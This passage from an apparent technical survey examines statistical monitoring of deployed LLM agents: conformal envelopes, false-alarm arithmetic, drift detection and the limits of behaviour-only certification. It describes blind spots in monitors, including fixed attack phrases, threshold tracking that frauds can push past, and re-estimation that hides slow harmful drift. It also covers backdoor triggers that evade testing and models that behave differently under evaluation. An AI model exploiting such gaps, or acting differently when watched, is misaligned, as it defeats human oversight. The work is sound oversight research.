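| Liu and colleagues | AgentBank | Full text | Classifier trained on labeled anomalies | About 17% | 82% |

Later systems also differ in whether they learn from labeled anomalies. *Skynet* (2026) starts from normal sessions alone and generates its own counterexamples from rules about how an agent's work should fit together. It argues that labeled anomalies are scarce and omit any threats missing from the list they came from. *Agent-Sentry* learns from both normal and attack sessions and sorts patterns into benign, adversarial and ambiguous. For ambiguous or unseen patterns, it also compares the proposed action with the user's request. On its own benchmark, it stopped over 90% of attacks and, in the best case, preserved 95% of the agent's usefulness.

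*DriftNet* (2026) is a classifier trained on labeled attacks. In one test it raised 14 false alarms and gave 12 of them an attack probability above 0.99, so a stricter threshold would have removed few of them. In the falsely flagged sessions, agents did things that hijacked agents also do. Some opened an outside website and extracted its links, and others did routine work such as applying security patches.

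### Do any of these systems have a finite-sample guarantee?

None of the four systems in the table has a stated finite-sample guarantee on coverage. Dang's confidence interval comes closest, because its upper limit of 7.0% is a valid bound on the share of tasks that the firewall breaks if the 100 held-out sessions are independent draws from the agent's normal work. Calibrating the other three systems on held-out normal sessions could give them a guarantee, as long as each session is first reduced to a single score.

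Monitors in neighboring fields already bound their false-alarm rates. *ConfGuard* (2026) bounds the expected rate at which a monitor wrongly makes a language-model agent abstain when planning machine maintenance. The experiment had only 50 engines for calibration, too few for a rate of 1%, so the monitor never intervened at that setting.

For a two-armed robot, *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) calibrates its alarm threshold on the highest smoothed score in each normal run and states a false alarm rate of at most α. But it averages the thresholds from 32 random halves of the normal runs, and the rank argument strictly covers only a threshold from one calibration sample.

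### What results on artificial anomalies can show

Artificial anomalies are useful because the tester knows what is wrong and at which step. Testers can compare two detectors on the same faults and find the kinds of fault that a detector misses. If a detector misses a changed recipient in a test, it will probably miss one in use. However, the detection rate applies only to the mix of faults that the tester created. An envelope that catches 91% of sessions with an irrelevant extra step may catch a much smaller share of frauds that need no extra step.

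Liu and colleagues tested how well their classifier works on new tasks. They trained a version without any sessions from embodied tasks, in which an agent acts in a simulated physical space, and then tested it on those sessions. Its F1 score, averaged over the normal and anomalous classes, was 83.1%, compared with 83.8% for the version trained with embodied tasks. This is good evidence that the classifier works on unfamiliar tasks, but weaker evidence that it detects unfamiliar faults, because the same procedure created the anomalies in every domain.

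In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) trained five detectors on AgentDrift, a set of synthetic sessions, and tested them on a different benchmark, AgentDojo, which contains recorded runs of real models under attack. The AUROC fell to between 0.47 and 0.52, no better than chance. When they trained the same types of detector on other AgentDojo tasks, the AUROC ranged from 0.74 to 0.996, so the AgentDojo sessions did contain the information the detectors needed.

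This is partly because both benchmarks contain clues unrelated to an agent's behavior. A classifier based only on words and word pairs reached an AUROC of 0.999 on AgentDrift. The benchmark's creators had used different templates for different kinds of session, and the token "2026" occurred in 74% of normal training sessions but in fewer than 5% of attacked ones. On AgentDojo, five fixed attack phrases occurred in 99.6% of hijacked sessions and in no normal ones. A detector can use such clues to get a nearly perfect score while learning almost nothing about hijacked agents. Scores can also be inflated when the same tasks appear in both training and test data. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Abbasi et al., 2026) reports that this overlap raised the AUROC by up to 25.8 points.

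An envelope fitted only to normal sessions can't memorize attack phrases, but a flawed test can still make it look better than it is. If the normal sessions come from one source and the attacks from another, any difference between the sources helps push the attacks outside the envelope. Dang takes normal sessions from ToolBench and attacks from Agent Security Bench. According to Abbasi and colleagues, the tests of *Skynet* also draw normal sessions and attacks from different sources.

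Real failures are a better test of detection, but only if the test also includes normal sessions. *Trajectory Guard* flagged 86% of 3,802 sessions from a security benchmark and 92% of 184 logged failures of multi-agent systems. Neither set includes normal sessions, so a detector that flagged everything would have scored 100% on both.

False alarm rates don't depend on invented faults, so they should be the easiest published numbers to trust. But many evaluations leave them out or measure them on few sessions.

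### Why most alarms are false when attacks are rare

Suppose one session in 10,000 is bad and the monitor has a 2% false alarm rate. Over 10,000 sessions, the monitor would raise about 200 false alarms, so even if it always catches the bad session, only about one alarm in 200 is real. At the refund shop, which handles 1,000 sessions a day, reviewers would check about 20 false alarms a day and see a real case about once every ten days.

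In general, if π is the share of bad sessions, D the share of them that the monitor catches and α the false alarm rate, then

share of alarms that are real = π·D / (π·D + (1 − π)·α)

Axelsson described this effect for intrusion detection in 2000. Better detection can't solve the problem, since the example already assumes perfect detection (D = 1). The table shows the share of alarms that are real at other rates, also with perfect detection.

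| False alarm rate | 1 bad session in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 34% | 4.8% | 0.5% |
| 0.2% | 83% | 33% | 4.8% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 91% | 50% |

If one session in 10,000 is bad, the operator needs a false alarm rate of 0.01% for half of the alarms to be real. Calibrating a threshold to that rate takes at least 9,999 normal sessions, and a threshold that strict would usually miss more bad sessions. Dang's test was far too small to show what share of alarms would be real. If the benign task failure rate is used as the false alarm rate, its interval of 0.2% to 7.0% means that anywhere from one alarm in 21 to about one in 700 would be real.

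Nobody knows the true share of bad sessions for most agents. It could be well above one in 10,000 for an agent that many attackers target, but the shares in published tests are far higher still. Abbasi and colleagues audited eleven evaluations, including those of all four systems in the comparison above. Attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the samples in test sets that also contained normal samples, and no evaluation varied that share. With so many bad samples, precision can be high even at a false alarm rate that would overwhelm reviewers in practice. Accuracy is just as misleading, because a detector that always answers "safe" can score well. It would be right 79.4% of the time in *Early Detection of Distributed Backdoors in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), and 99.99% of the time if one session in 10,000 were bad.

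Abbasi and colleagues calculated how the rarity of attacks affects the share of alarms that are real, using a simple detector based on tool counts and features such as session length. The detector had an AUROC of 0.879. With a threshold chosen on training data, it caught 77% of attacks and flagged 19% of the other sessions. If 2% of sessions were attacks, only 7.6% of its alarms would be real. If one session in 10,000 were an attack, the same detection and false alarm rates would give one real alarm in about 2,500.

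The result also depends on which normal sessions the test contains. The same detector flagged 12% of ordinary normal sessions but 39% of hard negatives, which are harmless sessions that are difficult to tell from attacks. If 2% of sessions were attacks, 11.7% of alarms would be real when all the normal sessions were ordinary, and 3.9% when they were all hard negatives. The share is likely to be closer to 3.9% for an agent that often does unusual but legitimate work.

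*Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) is a rare case in which researchers went back to measure false alarms on ordinary sessions, using thousands of them with 13 models. The first version of the study had estimated false alarms on sessions that involved poisoned data, where a defense had stopped the attack. The follow-up found that false alarms depended on the model and on how often a task required the agent to look up stored information before sending a message. The detector ignores recipient addresses, so it can't distinguish a deadline reminder to a colleague from a leak to an outsider. A false alarm rate measured on one agent may therefore not predict the rate for another.

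A second check that takes little compute can make a 2% false alarm rate tolerable. If it also has a false alarm rate of 2% and its errors are independent of the first check's, it reduces the 200 false alarms in the example to four, and one alarm in five is real. Independence is a strong assumption, because a session that applies security patches, for example, may trigger both checks for the same reason. Running the second check on sessions the first has flagged removes false alarms, whereas raising an alarm when either check flags a session adds them. Dang combines the firewall with Aegis in the second way, which reduced attack success from 2.2% to 0.8%, but reports no benign task failure rate for the combination.

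*Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) proposes learning to recognize false alarms. The operator supplies some sessions known to be safe, and the method looks for similar sessions among those that raised alarms. But the sessions known to be safe are often ones that never raised an alarm, so they may not resemble the false alarms.

### Structured workflows and open-ended agents

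An envelope should work best for an agent that does a few tasks in much the same way. Dang's results are consistent with this. Attack success averaged 2.2% across the three structured scenarios, compared with 8.6% for a travel planner and 12.6% for a research agent. The customer service model has 450 states, the travel planner's has 840 and the research agent's has 1,120, although each corpus had 500 sessions. The open-ended agents also have more tools and more legitimate ways to continue from each state, so an attack has more permitted paths to follow.

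Dang doesn't report a benign task failure rate for the open-ended agents, where unfamiliar but legitimate sequences should be most common. Dang also doesn't report the attack success rate without the firewall in the two open-ended scenarios, so readers can't tell how much of the difference comes from the firewall and how much from the agents themselves. Two scenarios are also a small sample.

*Automata from Agent Traces* gives some reason to think that agent behavior is more regular than it looks. It merges each of twelve public trace collections into a single state machine. The machines have only 7 to 43 states and replay held-out sessions with a fitness of at least 0.997, where 1 is a perfect fit. The large difference from Dang's 450 states for a single agent probably reflects how much detail each state contains. Fitness measures coverage, not tightness, so a coarse state machine may fit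 an open-ended agent well without excluding much misbehavior.

The only company test, in *TraceAegis*, used an agent with a fixed five-stage workflow, so it provides no evidence about open-ended work. *OpenClawBench* (2026) uses sessions from real agent runs, labeled for faults such as ignored errors and weak evidence. On these sessions, a fine-tuned model with 12 billion parameters did better than GPT-5.4, which had no special training, regardless of which model had produced the sessions. The fine-tuned model learned from thousands of labeled sessions, both normal and anomalous, so its success doesn't show that an envelope fitted only to normal sessions would work on the same data. There is even less evidence about attackers who adapt to the monitor. Of the eleven evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues audited, only Dang's included such attackers, and it tested them mainly on the structured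 customer-service agent.

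## What happens when the agent, its users or its tools change?

The coverage guarantee assumes that old and new sessions are exchangeable, but deployed agents and their surroundings keep changing. Drift is any change over time in the distribution of sessions. It can lower an envelope's coverage even if the operator built the envelope correctly.

### Announced and silent changes

An operator who rewrites the prompt, adds a tool or moves to a new model version knows the date of the change and can prepare for it. Other changes come without notice. A provider may update a model without changing its name, a tool may start returning results in a new format, and new customers may make new kinds of requests. In *Governing What You Cannot Observe*, Marín and Chaudhary (2026) point out that model updates, gradual changes to prompts and manipulation by attackers can all shift an agent's behavior without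 a change to its code.

An agent with persistent memory can also change as it works, because it retrieves notes it stored in past sessions. One misleading note can alter many later tool calls. *DriftGuard* (2026) scores each retrieved memory by whether neutralizing it would change the agent's action, stop an attack or rescue the task. Measuring this directly requires replaying the rest of the session, which is too slow for a live agent, so the method trains a model to predict the score before the agent acts.

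Some changes don't show up in the representation. *Recursive Governance* (2026) gives the example of an agent that keeps approving 73% of credit applications, but for different reasons than before. An envelope based on approval rates would miss this change. The paper proposes also monitoring the agent's written reasoning, but only as a proxy, since the written reasoning can stay the same while the underlying reasoning changes.

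### How fast agent sessions are changing

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how long the coding agent Claude Code works in each turn before it stops. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45, while the median stayed between 40 and 55 seconds. If an operator had set a limit of 25 minutes in October to flag one turn in 1,000, by January it would have flagged more than one in 1,000, though probably fewer than one in 100, because nearly every percentile below the 99th held steady.

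The increase was smooth across model releases, so an operator who re-estimated the envelope only at each release would have missed part of it. Users' habits probably contributed. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, and those with 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports rapid changes in the use of OpenAI's agent Codex. Weekly users grew more than fivefold between January and June 2026. The share of users who invoked a skill, a reusable set of instructions that may include scripts, rose from 5.4% to 26.6% between March and June. The share of individual users who set the agent at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold. These figures count users rather than sessions, so they don't measure how much the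 distribution of sessions changed.

### How much coverage a shift can cost

Let P be the old distribution of normal sessions and Q the new one. The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to the same region:

TV(P, Q) = max over regions A of |P(A) − Q(A)|

The envelope G is one of these regions, so

Q(G) ≥ P(G) − TV(P, Q)

Suppose the shop lets its agent issue gift cards, and 5% of sessions now involve one while the other 95% are distributed as before. The distance is at most 0.05, so an envelope with 99% coverage is guaranteed to cover only 94% of sessions after the change. If every gift-card session falls outside the envelope, coverage is 0.95 × 0.99, or 94.05%, and the shop gets about 60 false alarms per 1,000 normal sessions instead of 10. If all the gift-card sessions fall inside, coverage rises to 99.05%.

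The bound also holds when the distance is measured between the old and new distributions of scores instead of sessions. This distance is never larger than the distance between the session distributions and may be much smaller. A shift that leaves the distribution of scores unchanged does not reduce coverage.

Any difference in frequency that a record shows is a lower bound on the distance between the two distributions. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) reports that the share of Claude Code sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19% between October 2025 and April 2026, while operating software grew from 14% to 21% and writing and data analysis from about 10% to 20%. The growing categories together went from about 24% to 41%, so the distance is at least about 0.17. If an envelope covered 99% of sessions in October, the coverage bound could guarantee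 at most about 82% in April. The actual loss may be far smaller, since one envelope can cover several kinds of work. An upper limit on the distance is much harder to establish, because the distributions may differ in ways that nobody has measured.

### Reweighting old sessions

If the operator knows how the mix of sessions has changed, old sessions can still set the threshold. Reweighted conformal prediction has three steps.

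1. For each kind of session, divide its new frequency by its old frequency.
2. Give each calibration session, and the new session, a weight proportional to this ratio, so that all the weights add up to 1.
3. Set the threshold at the lowest score for which the calibration sessions up to that score have a total weight of at least 1 − α.

Suppose business customers grow from 10% to 30% of the shop's sessions. The old threshold flags 0.5% of private customers' normal sessions and 5.5% of business customers', so the overall false alarm rate doubles from 1% to 2%. The distance between the two mixes is 0.2, so the general bound would have allowed a rate as high as 21%. Reweighting counts each business session almost four times as much as a private one, which raises the threshold enough to bring the false alarm rate back to about 1%.

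Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that this restores the average guarantee if the ratios are correct. In the example, the ratios are correct only if each customer group behaves as it did before and just the proportions of the groups have changed. An operator who knows only a range of possible ratios can safely use the highest threshold that any of them gives.

The method also requires that every kind of session now in use was possible before, so it can't help with the gift cards, whose old frequency is zero. Groups that used to be rare are a problem too. If business customers grow from 1% to 20% of sessions, each business session has a ratio of 20. With 999 calibration sessions, a new business session then carries about 2% of the total weight. The calibration sessions carry only about 98%, which is less than the required 99%, so the threshold is infinite and every business session passes.

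For gradual drift, the operator can simply give recent sessions more weight. With weights wᵢ fixed in advance, Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that

coverage ≥ 1 − α − Σ wᵢ·TVᵢ

where TVᵢ measures how much the joint distribution of the data changes when calibration session i and the new session trade places. Suppose TVᵢ is 0.1 for the older half of the sample and zero for the newer half. Equal weights cost up to five percentage points of coverage, while giving the older half only a tenth of the weight reduces the cost to one point. The weights can't be too concentrated, though. The new session must weigh at least as much as any other, and the threshold is infinite if that weight exceeds α.

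### Adjusting the threshold after every session

Quantile tracking needs no knowledge of the change. After each session, the operator updates the threshold t by

t_new = t_old + η·(err − α)

where err is 1 if the session raised an alarm and 0 otherwise, and η is a step size. With α = 0.01, one alarm raises the threshold as much as 99 quiet sessions lower it. If the scores lie between 0 and B, the alarm rate over T sessions differs from α by at most (B + η)/(ηT), for any sequence of sessions. With B = 1 and η = 0.05, the difference is at most 2.1 percentage points after 1,000 sessions and 0.5 points after 4,200.

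This guarantee covers all alarms, true or false, so in the long run the method passes about 99% of sessions even if all of them are fraudulent. If the threshold is at 0.5, eleven frauds in a row with the maximum score push it above 1, and the twelfth passes. The operator can prevent this by leaving confirmed frauds out of the update, but then someone has to review the alarms promptly.

Quantile tracking also doesn't limit the size of the envelope. It can reach the right average by alternating between a threshold that passes everything and one that flags everything. Srinivas (2025), in *Online Conformal Prediction with Efficiency Guarantees*, studies how short intervals can be when an algorithm must choose one before each session and each session is a number between 0 and 1. Srinivas compares the length of these intervals with that of the shortest fixed interval that, in hindsight, would have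 covered a share 1 − α of the sessions.

If the sessions are exchangeable, an algorithm can match that length and fall short of the target coverage only by something of order √(log T/T). On arbitrary sequences it has to give up either size or coverage. Srinivas's algorithm keeps an interval until it has missed too often, then replaces it with an enlarged copy of the shortest interval that would have met the requirement. If its intervals are at most c times as long as the best fixed one, the number of misses can exceed the target by a factor of order

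ln(1/w) / ln c

where w is the smallest length the algorithm considers. With w = 0.001 and c = 5 this is 4.3, so if we ignore the unknown constant, the shop would get about 43 false alarms a day instead of 10. No algorithm can do substantially better on every sequence. Srinivas also proves that no single algorithm is optimal in both settings. An operator who wants protection against arbitrary change has to accept extra false alarms even if nothing changes.

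### Testing whether the stream has changed

A conformal martingale tests whether the stream as a whole still behaves as before. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) distinguishes this from flagging single unusual sessions. Like the sequential test in *agentnorm*, a conformal martingale is based on betting.

1. Compare each new session's score with all scores so far and compute its p-value, which is small for an unusual session.
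2. Start with one unit of money and multiply it after each session by 2(1 − p), or another factor that averages at most 1 when nothing has changed.
3. Report drift if the money ever reaches 1/δ.

If the sessions are exchangeable, the p-values are independent, and the money ever reaches 20 with a probability of at most 5%.

This test weakens as new sessions join the reference sample. Suppose the shop has 1,000 sessions on record when behavior changes, and the new sessions all score higher than the old ones. The first new session has a p-value of about 0.001. After 1,000 new sessions, half of the reference sample is new, and the next session's p-value averages about 0.25. *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (2026) notes that this weakening is strongest when the change comes early. If a harmful change is present from the start, the whole stream is exchangeable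 and the test has nothing to detect. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) shows this in simulations. Even when the shift came somewhat later and reduced a classifier's accuracy by more than 10%, only a small fraction of the tests detected it. The paper also notes that these tests don't generally distinguish harmful shifts from harmless ones.

The remedy is to freeze the reference sample so that new sessions never join it. All p-values then share that sample's random error, and a bettor could profit from the error even without drift. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (Liu, Prinster and Orabona, 2026) builds on a method by Shaer and colleagues that charges a penalty on each bet to cancel this profit. In its simplest form, with 999 reference sessions and 95% confidence, the bettor gains only if the average p-value differs from 0.5 by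 more than 0.043.

The gift-card shift moves the average by at most about 2.5 points, so this test would probably never detect it. The shop would need about 3,000 reference sessions just to reduce the penalty to that level. But the same shift could raise the number of false alarms from 10 to 60 a day, an increase that would be easy to notice. A betting test on the alarm rate is therefore better suited to changes in a small share of sessions.

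A change also takes longer to detect after a longer stable period. With the factor 2(1 − p), money typically shrinks by about 26% per session during a stable period. If every session after a change has a p-value below one half, money grows by about 47% per session. A test that starts at the moment of the change needs about eight sessions to reach 20, but one that has already run for 1,000 stable sessions needs about 800 more sessions after the change. Any constant bet has this problem to some degree. Liu, Prinster and Orabona divide the starting money among many bettors who start at different times, so some of it is still unused when the change comes. The delay then grows only with the logarithm of the stable period's length, and they prove that no method can avoid this growth. On synthetic data and corrupted images, their method detected shifts two to five times faster than earlier methods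 after 4,000 to 8,000 stable observations.

### One envelope for several distributions

Some changes recur, such as a holiday season. If the operator has a separate record for each condition, one envelope can cover them all. Yang and Jin (2026), in *Multi-Distribution Robust Conformal Prediction*, compute a new session's p-value against each record and keep the largest. The session raises an alarm only if it is unusual compared with every record, so the envelope is the union of the separate envelopes. Its coverage is at least 1 − α for each condition and for any mixture of them, and the operator doesn't need to know which condition applies. The method assumes that each new session comes from one of the recorded distributions.

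The union can be much larger than a single envelope. If the average refund doubles to 80 dollars in the holiday season, the 99% range grows from 0 to 184 dollars in ordinary weeks to 0 to 368 dollars in that season. The union of the two ranges is 0 to 368 dollars, and the shop applies it all year. It therefore no longer flags refunds between 184 and 368 dollars in ordinary weeks. Only one normal refund in 10,000 is above 368 dollars in those weeks.

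A set smaller than the union can sometimes have the same guarantee. Yang and Jin show that the smallest set with this guarantee is a level set of a weighted sum of the densities, with positive weights only for the distributions that are hardest to cover. Their method learns a score that approximates this sum. In experiments on satellite images and medical data, the resulting sets were often nearly as small as those for a single source.

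### Starting again after a version change

A new model, prompt or tool can change every kind of session at once. The old record doesn't show by how much, so the operator doesn't know the ratios for reweighting or the total variation distance. The safest approach is to treat the new version as a new agent with its own envelope. Calibration is the easy part, since 299 new normal sessions are enough for a 99% envelope. The shop collects that many in about seven hours, though sessions from those hours may not represent a whole week.

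The operator should discard the old threshold but can keep the representation, the customer groups and the score. The only risk of keeping the old version's score is that the envelope may be larger than necessary. Once there are enough new sessions, the operator can fit a new score and compare the volumes of the two envelopes.

The shop can also replay recorded requests through the new version before release and calibrate a provisional threshold on the results. Replaying reveals large differences early, but it can't show how customers would have responded to the new agent's answers. While both versions are running, the union of their envelopes covers any mixture of the two.

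### The danger of automatic re-estimation

Many operators would rather update the envelope automatically, for example with the rolling baseline that AWS recommends. This keeps false alarms low, but it can hide a slow harmful change. Suppose the shop's agent learns from its memory that generous refunds end conversations sooner, and the average refund grows by 3% a month, from 40 to 57 dollars over a year. With a frozen limit of 184 dollars, alarms rise from 10 to 40 per 1,000 refunds, so somebody will probably investigate. If the shop recalculates the limit every month from the previous month's refunds, it gets about 11 alarms per 1,000 throughout the year.

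Bad sessions may also be in the record from the beginning. Suppose 0.5% of the recorded sessions are frauds of between 499 and 501 dollars. These amounts are so close together that their density is about ten times the level at the edge of the envelope. The minimum-volume set therefore includes them as a separate interval two dollars wide, and every later fraud in that range passes.

A robust estimator limits the influence of a small share of bad data. The shop could restrict the envelope to a single interval, which is the one-dimensional case of the minimum-volume ellipsoid. The interval would run from 0 to about 212 dollars and exclude the frauds. This works only if bad sessions make up less than α of the record. If frauds were 2% of the record, any interval containing 99% of the sessions would include some of them.

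An operator can combine re-estimation with a frozen sample by comparing every proposed envelope with both the original and the previous one. Small monthly changes then add up to a visible difference from the original. A person can decide whether that difference reflects new customers or a fault before approving the update.

*Nautilus Compass* (2026), a drift monitor for agents, includes such a review. Users label each alert as correct or false, and the software uses the labels to propose a new set of reference texts. It then evaluates both the old and proposed sets to catch any loss of performance. The thresholds come from a synthetic set of 100 prompts, half of them normal. Even if none of the 50 normal prompts raised an alert, the actual false alarm rate could be as high as 5.8% at 95% confidence. Users also label only alerts, so they don't review harmful changes that never trigger one.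 The operator could add a random sample of sessions without alerts to the review.

### RiskGate

Marín and Chaudhary's framework, RiskGate, deals with the same danger by never loosening its limits automatically. It compares recent transaction outcomes and tool calls with a reference, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. Other components test for unequal treatment of customer groups and check for suspicious sequences, such as five transfers of $4,800 to the same recipient. When risk rises, an automatic controller can only tighten the limits or stop the agent, so an attacker can't gradually train it to loosen them. Harmless drift can also tighten the limits, though, and a person would then have to loosen them.

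By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation distance is at most the square root of half the divergence, so a divergence of 0.005 can lower coverage by at most five percentage points. Estimating such a small divergence takes a lot of data. With ten tools and a window of 900 independent calls, chance alone produces an average estimate of about 0.005. The bound also applies only to changes in the mix of tools, and a session can change in many other ways.

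RiskGate's theory guarantees that the controller always has a permitted action, but stopping the agent counts as one, so the guarantee doesn't show that the agent can keep working safely. Marín and Chaudhary say the design favors false alarms over missed violations. But the rule for learning the alarm threshold penalizes a false positive twice as heavily as a false negative, which, on the usual meaning of these terms, favors fewer alarms. Marín and Chaudhary support the framework by comparing it against published types of agent failure and working through two attacks mathematically. They leave quantitative evaluation to later work, so RiskGate's false alarm rate and how quickly it detects drift are still unknown.

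## What can an envelope certify, and what can it not?

A calibrated envelope supports a precise claim about one population of sessions. For the refund agent, the shop could write the claim down as a certificate:

> With 95% confidence, at least 99% of the refund agent's normal sessions fall inside the envelope. A session is normal if a reviewer would find no fraud or error in it. The envelope uses each session's number of tool calls, refund amount in dollars and duration in seconds. The claim covers independent sessions from the same population as those of October 1 to 20, 2026, with the same model, prompt, tools and mix of customers. The shop set the envelope's threshold using 999 reviewed normal sessions, drawn at random and used for nothing else.

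The 95% confidence describes the method. If many operators followed it, at most about one in twenty of their certificates would be false. The threshold that gives this confidence is the fifth-largest calibration score.

The certificate gives the share of normal sessions that fall inside the envelope. Shortening this to "the agent behaves normally 99% of the time" changes it to a claim about the share of all sessions that are normal. The certificate could be true even if a tenth of the agent's sessions were fraudulent.

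### Normal sessions and safe sessions

An operator cannot conclude from the certificate that sessions inside the envelope are safe. A 38-dollar refund to an attacker's card can have the same three numbers as a legitimate refund, and it would then pass.

An agent can also complete the user's task and still cause harm. *OSGuard* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer, includes a task in which the user asks the agent to clear the YouTube history. The browsing history also contains other entries that the agent should keep. An agent that deletes everything completes the task but fails the safety check, which inspects the state of the computer afterwards. If most recorded runs had deleted everything, that behavior would fall inside the envelope, and the envelope might flag an agent that deleted only the YouTube entries, one by one.

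Sessions outside the envelope are not necessarily harmful either. If fraud is rare, most of them are normal, so a shop that blocked them all would also block about five honest customers a day.

The certificate also doesn't cover situations missing from the October population. If the shop had no Portuguese-speaking customers in October, its record contains no evidence about how the agent handles requests in Portuguese.

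### A policy that passes every test

Any method that judges an agent only by its recorded behavior has this gap. Liu argues this in *Behavior-Only Deployment Certification Requires Bridge Assumptions* using two policies (a policy is the rule an agent uses to choose its next action).

1. An evaluator runs the agent in a fixed set of tests and reads the transcripts. The evaluator wants to know whether the agent's risk in deployment is below some limit.
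2. Deployment includes a set B of situations that the tests never reach.
3. Take a safe policy, and construct an unsafe one that copies it in every situation the tests can reach but fails in B.
4. Both policies produce the same test transcripts with the same probabilities.
5. Any way of judging the transcripts therefore accepts both policies equally often. If it nearly always certifies the safe one, it nearly always certifies the unsafe one too.

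The conclusion also applies to envelopes, because an envelope uses only part of the transcript. More test sessions don't help if none of them can reach B.

If the tests reach B with a small probability q per session, detection is possible but slow. The transcripts differ only if at least one of N sessions reaches B, which has probability 1 − (1 − q)ᴺ. The chance of rejecting the unsafe policy can exceed the chance of rejecting the safe one by at most this amount. An evaluator who wants to reject the unsafe policy 95% of the time and the safe one at most 5% of the time therefore needs

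1 − (1 − q)ᴺ ≥ 0.9, or N ≥ about 2.3/q

For a situation that occurs in one session in 10,000, that is about 23,000 sessions, more than the shop has on record. In Liu's general result, the number of episodes is of order 1/q.

The argument depends on the assumption that a policy can behave in any way at all outside the tests. An agent can match a safe one on the tests and fail elsewhere without anyone designing it to do so. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, gives the example of a self-driving car whose test data include few snowy roads and whose owner lives in a snowy region. Testing can also change an agent's behavior. According to Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), evaluations for behaviors such as deception increasingly have to deal with models that can distinguish a test from deployment and adapt their responses. An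 envelope fitted to production sessions partly avoids this problem because those sessions are not tests.

Srivastava proves a closely related limit with explicit constants. A hidden condition, or trigger, holds in a share q of test sessions and a larger share w of deployed ones. The unsafe model behaves exactly like the safe one unless the trigger is present, and then it causes an extra loss L. For at least one of the two models, any estimate of the deployment risk from N test sessions has an average error of at least

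(w·L/4)·(1 − q)ᴺ

Suppose the trigger occurs in one in 10,000 test sessions but in 20% of deployed sessions, and always causes a loss of 1. After 1,000 tests, the average error is still at least 4.5 percentage points.

This result concerns a tester who draws sessions at random. A tester who chooses each query based on earlier answers might find the trigger sooner. Srivastava constructs triggers so scattered that no strategy helps, but they are on average as rare in deployment as in testing, so the guaranteed error is tiny. Srivastava needs cryptography to make a trigger that is common in deployment but impossible for a skilled tester to find. Someone in the deployment environment holds a secret key and uses it to create inputs that set off the failure. The limit is therefore much more worrying for a deliberate backdoor than for an accidental gap like the snow, which a tester could find by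 choosing to test in winter.

### The arithmetic of rare failures

Suppose reviewers check N independent sessions and find no failures. The calculation behind the smallest calibration samples also gives a 95% upper bound on the failure rate p:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N) ≈ 3/N

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The table applies it to the shop's 1,000 sessions a day, assuming a reviewer needs one minute per session.

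| Upper bound on the failure rate | Sessions without a failure | Time to collect them | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 3 days | 50 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 1 month | 500 hours |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 10 months | 5,000 hours |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 8 years | 50,000 hours |

Ordinary use can't establish a bound of one in a million, because collecting enough sessions would take eight years and no operator runs the same agent that long. Simulated sessions are faster to collect, but the bound then applies only to the simulation.

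A single failure raises the bound from 3/N to about 4.7/N. With more failures, the operator can use the exact binomial bound. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026), which deals with robots, gives the example of 12 failures in 500 episodes, where the observed rate is 2.4% and the 95% upper bound is about 3.9%.

The same paper distinguishes a supervised system from the policy running inside it. When a supervisor stops an episode early, nobody knows how it would have ended, so the cautious choice is to count it as a failure. This also applies to an envelope that blocks sessions. Suppose reviewers find no failures in 3,000 sessions, but the envelope stopped 15 of them. Counting those 15 as failures raises the upper bound on the unsupervised agent's failure rate from 0.1% to about 0.8%.

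These bounds also hold only if sessions are independent. Failures at the shop may come in bursts, for example when a supplier changes the format of its order numbers. A month without failures is then weaker evidence than it would be if the sessions were independent.

The shop can use the rule of three to add a claim about harm to its certificate. Reviewers could check 3,000 randomly chosen sessions from inside the envelope. If they find no harm, and would have recognized it, the shop can state with 95% confidence that at most 0.1% of the sessions inside are harmful. The evidence for this claim comes from the reviewers, and the envelope only defines which sessions the claim covers.

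### Predicting an agent's choices under new conditions

Liu's argument allows an agent to do anything in unfamiliar situations. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, ask how much an observer can predict about a more consistent agent. They assume that the agent always chooses the decision with the highest expected utility according to an internal causal model of the world. They also assume grounding, which means that this model correctly predicts the effects of each decision in the environment where the observer recorded the agent's behavior.

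The observer sees the agent's decisions and their results but not its internal model. Several models can fit the same record but imply different best decisions under new conditions. The observer can rule out a decision only if the same alternative is better in every model that fits.

Their example is a medical system that chooses between two treatments. In the record, 40% of patients have a certain blood pressure level. The system will now treat patients who all take a second drug that gives them that level. Under one internal model, treatment 1 would succeed for 80% of these patients and treatment 0 for 20%. Under another, treatment 1 would succeed for 40% and treatment 0 for 80%. Both models match the record exactly, so the observer can't predict which treatment the system will choose.

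In this simple case, the observer can rule out treatment 0 only if

P₁(level present and success) + P₀(level present and failure) > 1

where P₁ and P₀ are the probabilities under each treatment in the original environment. The sum here is 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6. Neither term can exceed the share of patients who have the level. If the treatment doesn't affect that share, it must be above one half before the observer can rule out anything.

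This condition is hard for an operator to meet. Suppose 30% of recorded sessions included a photo, and the shop now starts requiring one with every return. Even if the refund agent satisfies all the assumptions, the shop can't use the record to rule out that the agent will now refuse every refund.

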